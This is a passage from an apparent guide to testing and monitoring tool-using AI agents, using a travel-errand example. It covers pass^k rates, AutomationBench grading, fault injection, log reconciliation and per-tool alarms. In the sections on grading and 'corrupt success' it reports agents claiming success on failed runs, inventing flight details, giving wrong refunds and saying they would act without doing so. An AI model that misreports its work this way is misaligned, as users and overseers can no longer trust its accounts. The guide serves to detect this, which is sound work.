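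Attempts at the same task usually aren't independent, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and succeeds 90% of the time at the other half, for an average of 95%. If the developer picks one task at random and repeats it 20 times, the chance of 20 successes is 56%, compared with 36% if every attempt independently had a 95% chance. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports that GPT-5 completed 79% of simulated shop tasks per attempt. Its pass^4, the rate of succeeding on all four attempts at a task, was 58%, while independent attempts would give 39%. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 67% for one attempt and 58% for three in a row, while independent attempts would give 30%.

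If the consultant gives her assistant 20 different errands, drawn at random from the same mix, the lower figure applies, and the chance that all of them succeed is 36%. The measured pass^k is the better guide for someone who repeats one errand every week.

Attempts can also fail together. If the airline renames a field tonight, every flight change may fail tomorrow, so 20 successes in one afternoon are weak evidence about next month. Spreading the runs over several days helps a little.

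### How little a clean test proves

Suppose the assistant completes 300 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The developer therefore can't confidently rule out a rate of about 1%, which would mean 100 failures in every 10,000 errands. The highest plausible rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, which gives 10% after 30 runs, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000.

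The runs also have to cover different tasks. *AssetForge* (2026), which creates practice tasks for business agents, tests its models three times on each of 600 tasks and warns that the 1,800 runs are not 1,800 distinct tasks. Likewise, 300 runs of the Dublin errand show how reliably the agent does that errand but little about how it handles refunds.

### Grading the final records

An agent's own message is a poor basis for judging whether a run succeeded, so many tests use a program to compare the services' final records with the intended ones. AutomationBench, from the workflow company Zapier, does this across 47 simulated business applications.

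In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent must mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and tell the right team. The customer database contains three similar companies. A spreadsheet lists an old and a new exchange rate, and the rules for who gets the notice are in an email that the prompt doesn't mention. The program then makes six checks:

- The right deal, and not one with a similar name, is marked as won.
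- The executive team has an email with the correct value, $156,000.
- The support team has one too, because the parent company has an urgent open case.
- Three other teams have no such email.

The agent passes only if it satisfies all six checks. The checks for unwanted emails prevent an agent from passing by emailing everyone. An agent that does nothing would satisfy those checks, so the current version gives no credit for them alone, according to *Occamy-1.0* (2026).

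This method can miss damage that nobody wrote a check for. It can also miss a double charge that the agent later refunded, because the final balance may be correct. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) doesn't score the agent's message, but when Shepard and Salimans looked at failed runs separately, they found that three leading models had declared success in 72–91% of them. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) points out that a single pass or fail for a whole workflow can't distinguish an agent that recovered from a sign-in error from one that never met an error. A developer who wants to know whether recovery works has to record it separately.

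### Successes that broke the rules

An agent can also leave the right records after doing something it shouldn't have. Cao and colleagues at the travel technology company Amadeus call this corrupt success. Advani notes that it doesn't overlap with false success, because every false success is a failed task.

They ran three models four times on each airline and shop task in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. A GPT-5 judge then read each transcript alongside the company's policy and the task's expected result. It checked whether the agent had:

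- followed the policy in its actions
- described the policy correctly
- done what it said it had done
- reported data accurately
- respected the user's stated wishes
- answered the user's questions

Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and type of task. The table shows the successes that passed every check.

| Model and tasks | One attempt succeeds | Without a violation | All four succeed | Without a violation |
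|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral Large 3, shop | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

Mistral outperformed Kimi on shop tasks only when violations were not counted. Mistral's typical errors included wrong refund amounts and invented flight details. GPT-5 sometimes said it would take an action the user had confirmed, but never made the API call.

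Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline cases that the judge flagged and confirmed about 94–95% of them for each model. That check can't reveal violations the judge missed, and the judge, GPT-5, may have flagged too few in its own runs. The gate also treats every violation alike, so a misquoted rule counts as much as a forbidden refund. The 27–78% range therefore measures how often something went wrong, not how often customers were harmed.

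Some of the faults lay in tau-bench itself. The simulated customer occasionally ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent could not carry it out and passed by accident. Sierra, the company behind tau-bench, has since corrected the older tasks. Such faults can change scores a lot. Princeton HAL's *Provider* page lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 53% on the original airline tasks and 72% on a cleaned version. A developer should read a sample of passes and failures before trusting any score, including one from their own tests.

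### Scores in late 2026

Shepard and Salimans reported in April that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of AutomationBench tasks. By 4 December, the best scores on Zapier's leaderboard ranged from 43% in human resources (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 68% in marketing and operations (Gemini 4 Neon). Zapier has revised the test since April, but the rise is so large that the changes are unlikely to explain most of it.

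The testing company Artificial Analysis scores Zapier's private tasks differently, giving partial credit. Its *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) divides nearly 12,000 checks into objectives, which the agent must achieve, and guardrails, which hold at the start and must still hold at the end. In July the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 48.6%. By 29 November, Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* showed Gemini 4 Neon completing 94% of objectives, but only 79.3% without breaking a guardrail.

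The table shows these scores alongside results from other tests of agents that use tools. The banking result is from Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, and the EnterpriseOps-Gym result is from an announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026). CodingFleet collected the MCP Atlas scores in its *MCP Atlas Leaderboard*. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) introduced Toolathlon.

| Test | What it grades | Best score | Date |
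|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Final records, with every check passed | 43–68%, by business area | 4 December 2026 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Objectives completed without breaking a guardrail | 79.3% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 29 November 2026 |
| tau3-bench, banking | Final records and required communication | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) | 1 December 2026 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA | Final database records | 51% (Claude Fable 5) | July 2026 |
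| MCP Atlas | Facts in the agent's answer | 83.6% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | June 2026 |
| Toolathlon | Results in 32 applications, checked by a program | 38.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | October 2025 |

The Toolathlon figure is too old to describe current models. MCP Atlas uses 36 real MCP servers, but *MCP-Atlas* (2026) describes using a judge to help grade the factual claims in an answer. A high score is therefore better evidence that an agent can find information than that it can change records safely. CodingFleet warns that the companies used different harnesses, so Gemini's 83.6% and Claude Fable 5's 83.3% can't be ranked. There are only 97 banking tasks, according to *Verify by Doing* (2026), and they involve one company's systems. The top three models' scores on them differ by less than one task.

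None of these scores predicts how the Dublin errand will go. Zapier made its tasks hard by hiding information and planting misleading records. On a set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97% in April. AutomationBench also leaves out authentication, so an agent never loses its permission during the test. The developer still has to test the agent with the services it will use, including when those services fail.

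### Making a service fail on purpose

Fault injection means causing a chosen failure in a controlled test. The developer picks a change, such as the flight change, and puts a small program between the harness and a test copy of the airline's API. When the request arrives, the program fails in a set way:

```
lost request:  don't make the change; return a timeout
lost reply:    make the change; return a timeout
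late arrival:  return a timeout; make the change 90 seconds later
sent twice:    make the change twice; return one success reply
```

The first three cases look the same to the agent, so a developer who tests only one of them may reward a habit of always retrying, or of never retrying. The program should also wait for every late request to be processed before comparing the final records with the intended ones, or it will miss the duplicate.

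If the airline offers no test environment, the developer can build a stand-in from the airline's documentation. The stand-in will reproduce any mistake in the documentation, so it can't replace testing with a few small real bookings.

Published suites differ most in whether a failed request can have taken effect. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, injects failures into simulated scheduling, travel, support and shopping tasks. LIMBO, the suite that Li built to study duplicates, covers a different set:

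| Fault | ReliabilityBench | LIMBO |
|---|---|---|
| The request never takes effect | Yes | Yes |
| A rate limit | Yes | Yes |
| A renamed field | Yes | Yes |
| A block that retrying can't clear | Yes, a suspended account | Yes, a long outage |
| Outdated data | Yes | Only through records that lag |
| Unexpectedly empty data | Yes | No |
| The change happens but the reply gets lost | No | Yes |
| The change happens late | No | Yes |
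| The change happens twice | No | Yes |
| The service completes half a batch | No | Yes |
| The agent's permission expires | No | No |

In ReliabilityBench, a timeout returns an error without running the tool. Agents passed 98.75% of runs where timeouts were the only fault, and Gupta concludes that they handle timeouts well. But retrying was always safe in those runs, so the score can't show whether an agent would pay twice if the first payment went through and the reply was lost. Rate limits seemed hardest, at 93.75%, but with 80 runs for each fault, the gap is only four runs. The models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also old.

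ToolMaze has the same gap. APIFlow-Bench covers longer work, with up to 20 dependent tasks that each begin with a failed call and a truthful error message. Testing for an agent that makes payments should start with the LIMBO faults, plus an expired token.

### A test plan for the Dublin errand

A small plan can cover the faults most likely to harm the consultant:

| What the services do | What the final records must show | What the report must say |
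|---|---|---|
| Everything works | One Friday meeting, one Friday ticket, one £35 charge, one calendar entry, one email | Done, with each item checked |
| Friday's flights are full | Thursday's meeting and ticket, no charge, no email | Not done, with the reason |
| The calendar token expires | No changes until she reconnects it | Calendar not checked |
| The airline changes the ticket, but its reply gets lost | One change and one £35 charge | Done, or unknown until the read-back |
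| The airline never gets the request | One change at most | Done only if the ticket is for Friday |
| The change lands 90 seconds late | One change and one £35 charge | Unknown until it lands |
| The calendar returns an outdated copy of Friday | No meeting on top of the one a colleague added | The clash, or that Friday is unconfirmed |
| The email bounces | The other changes still in place | The client hasn't received the message |

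For each run, a program should also check that the log shows an approval before every change that needs one, and that the approval has the same date and price as the change. This catches corrupt successes, where the final records look right but the agent acted without the required approval.

The developer should vary the wording too. When Gupta reworded requests, reordered their details and added distractions, success fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. The developer could ask the assistant to "push Dublin back a day" in some runs and give the date as 11/12 in others.

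Thirty runs of each row make 240 in total. That is enough to find common faults, although an agent with a 10% failure rate could still produce 30 clean runs. The developer can test the harness's own code, such as the part that attaches idempotency keys, thousands of times without a model and at almost no cost, and keep the expensive runs for testing the model's decisions. A change of model, prompt or tool description can alter those decisions and is therefore a reason to run the plan again.

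### Matching the agent's log against the services' records

Tests can't anticipate every fault in a live service. Reconciliation can detect faults that the tests missed by comparing the agent's log with each service's own records on a schedule. Unlike a read-back, it can also find actions the agent has no record of completing and changes that the service reversed hours later.

For each action, the harness should log the approved details, the idempotency key, the service's identifier and the verdict. The agent must not be able to edit this log. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes structured records that reveal tampering. The matching program should query the service with its own code, since reusing the agent's read-back code would repeat any mistake in it.

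Suppose the developer's agent attempted 1,000 flight changes with one airline yesterday. Its log lists 960 as confirmed, 30 as failed and 10 as unknown. The airline's records show 971 changes made through the agent. These figures are invented:

| Agent's log | Airline's records | Cases | Changes | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | One matching change | 951 | 951 | None |
| Confirmed | Two changes | 3 | 6 | Refund the extra charge and check the keys |
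| Confirmed | One change at a different price | 2 | 2 | Tell the user and correct the charge |
| Confirmed | No change | 4 | 0 | Tell the user today, before she travels |
| Failed | No change | 29 | 0 | None |
| Failed | One change | 1 | 1 | Tell the user, who may have booked again |
| Unknown | One change | 7 | 7 | Mark as done |
| Unknown | No change | 3 | 0 | Wait until the change can no longer arrive |
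| No entry | One change | 4 | 4 | Look for a crash or a gap in the log |

Changes have to be matched case by case, because comparing totals can hide errors. Here, 14 cases need correcting, even though the confirmed and unknown changes add up to 970, only one fewer than the airline's 971.

Nine of the 960 confirmed changes (0.9%) were wrong. The developer can use this rate to decide how much to check each action. The program should match the two sets of records again a day later, because changes made near midnight may appear under different dates in each.

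### Setting an alarm for each tool

A single alarm on an agent's overall failure rate can miss a serious fault in one tool. If 50,000 calendar calls fail 0.1% of the time and 1,000 airline calls fail 20% of the time, the combined failure rate is about 0.5%. AWS recommends tracking success rates, types of error and response times for each tool, and setting alarms that combine several signals. If a tool's replies are slowing and its timeouts are increasing, it may be close to failing, even if neither figure alone would trigger an alarm.

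A silent failure won't lower a tool's success rate, so the developer also needs alarms for mismatches found in reconciliation and for sudden increases in empty results. The threshold should depend on how much harm the failure could cause. A single duplicate payment justifies an alert. For calendar entries, suppose that four mismatches a day is normal and that they occur independently. An alarm set at five would go off on more than a third of ordinary days, and people would soon ignore it. An alarm set at ten would go off by chance about once in four months.

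### When the developer can't see the account

The developer of a consumer assistant often has no right to browse the consultant's bank or airline records. Someone else can still do the matching:

| Who | How | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The harness, for the user | It uses her read-only token and sends the developer only counts | It needs her consent and a working token |
| The user | She compares a weekly list of payments with her bank statement | She may not read it |
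| Her employer | Its finance team adds the agent's log to the checks it already makes | It covers only company accounts |
| The service | It matches the agent's keys or booking numbers against its own records | It has to agree to do so |
| The payment company | It lists charges to cards issued for the agent | It can't show whether the shop delivered |

For the consultant, the harness is the most practical choice. It could check her bookings and payments overnight, alert her to any mismatch and report to the developer only that one of her six actions didn't match. If her airline token has expired, the harness should count her airline actions as unchecked. Counting them as matches would make the agent look most reliable for users whose accounts the harness can no longer read.
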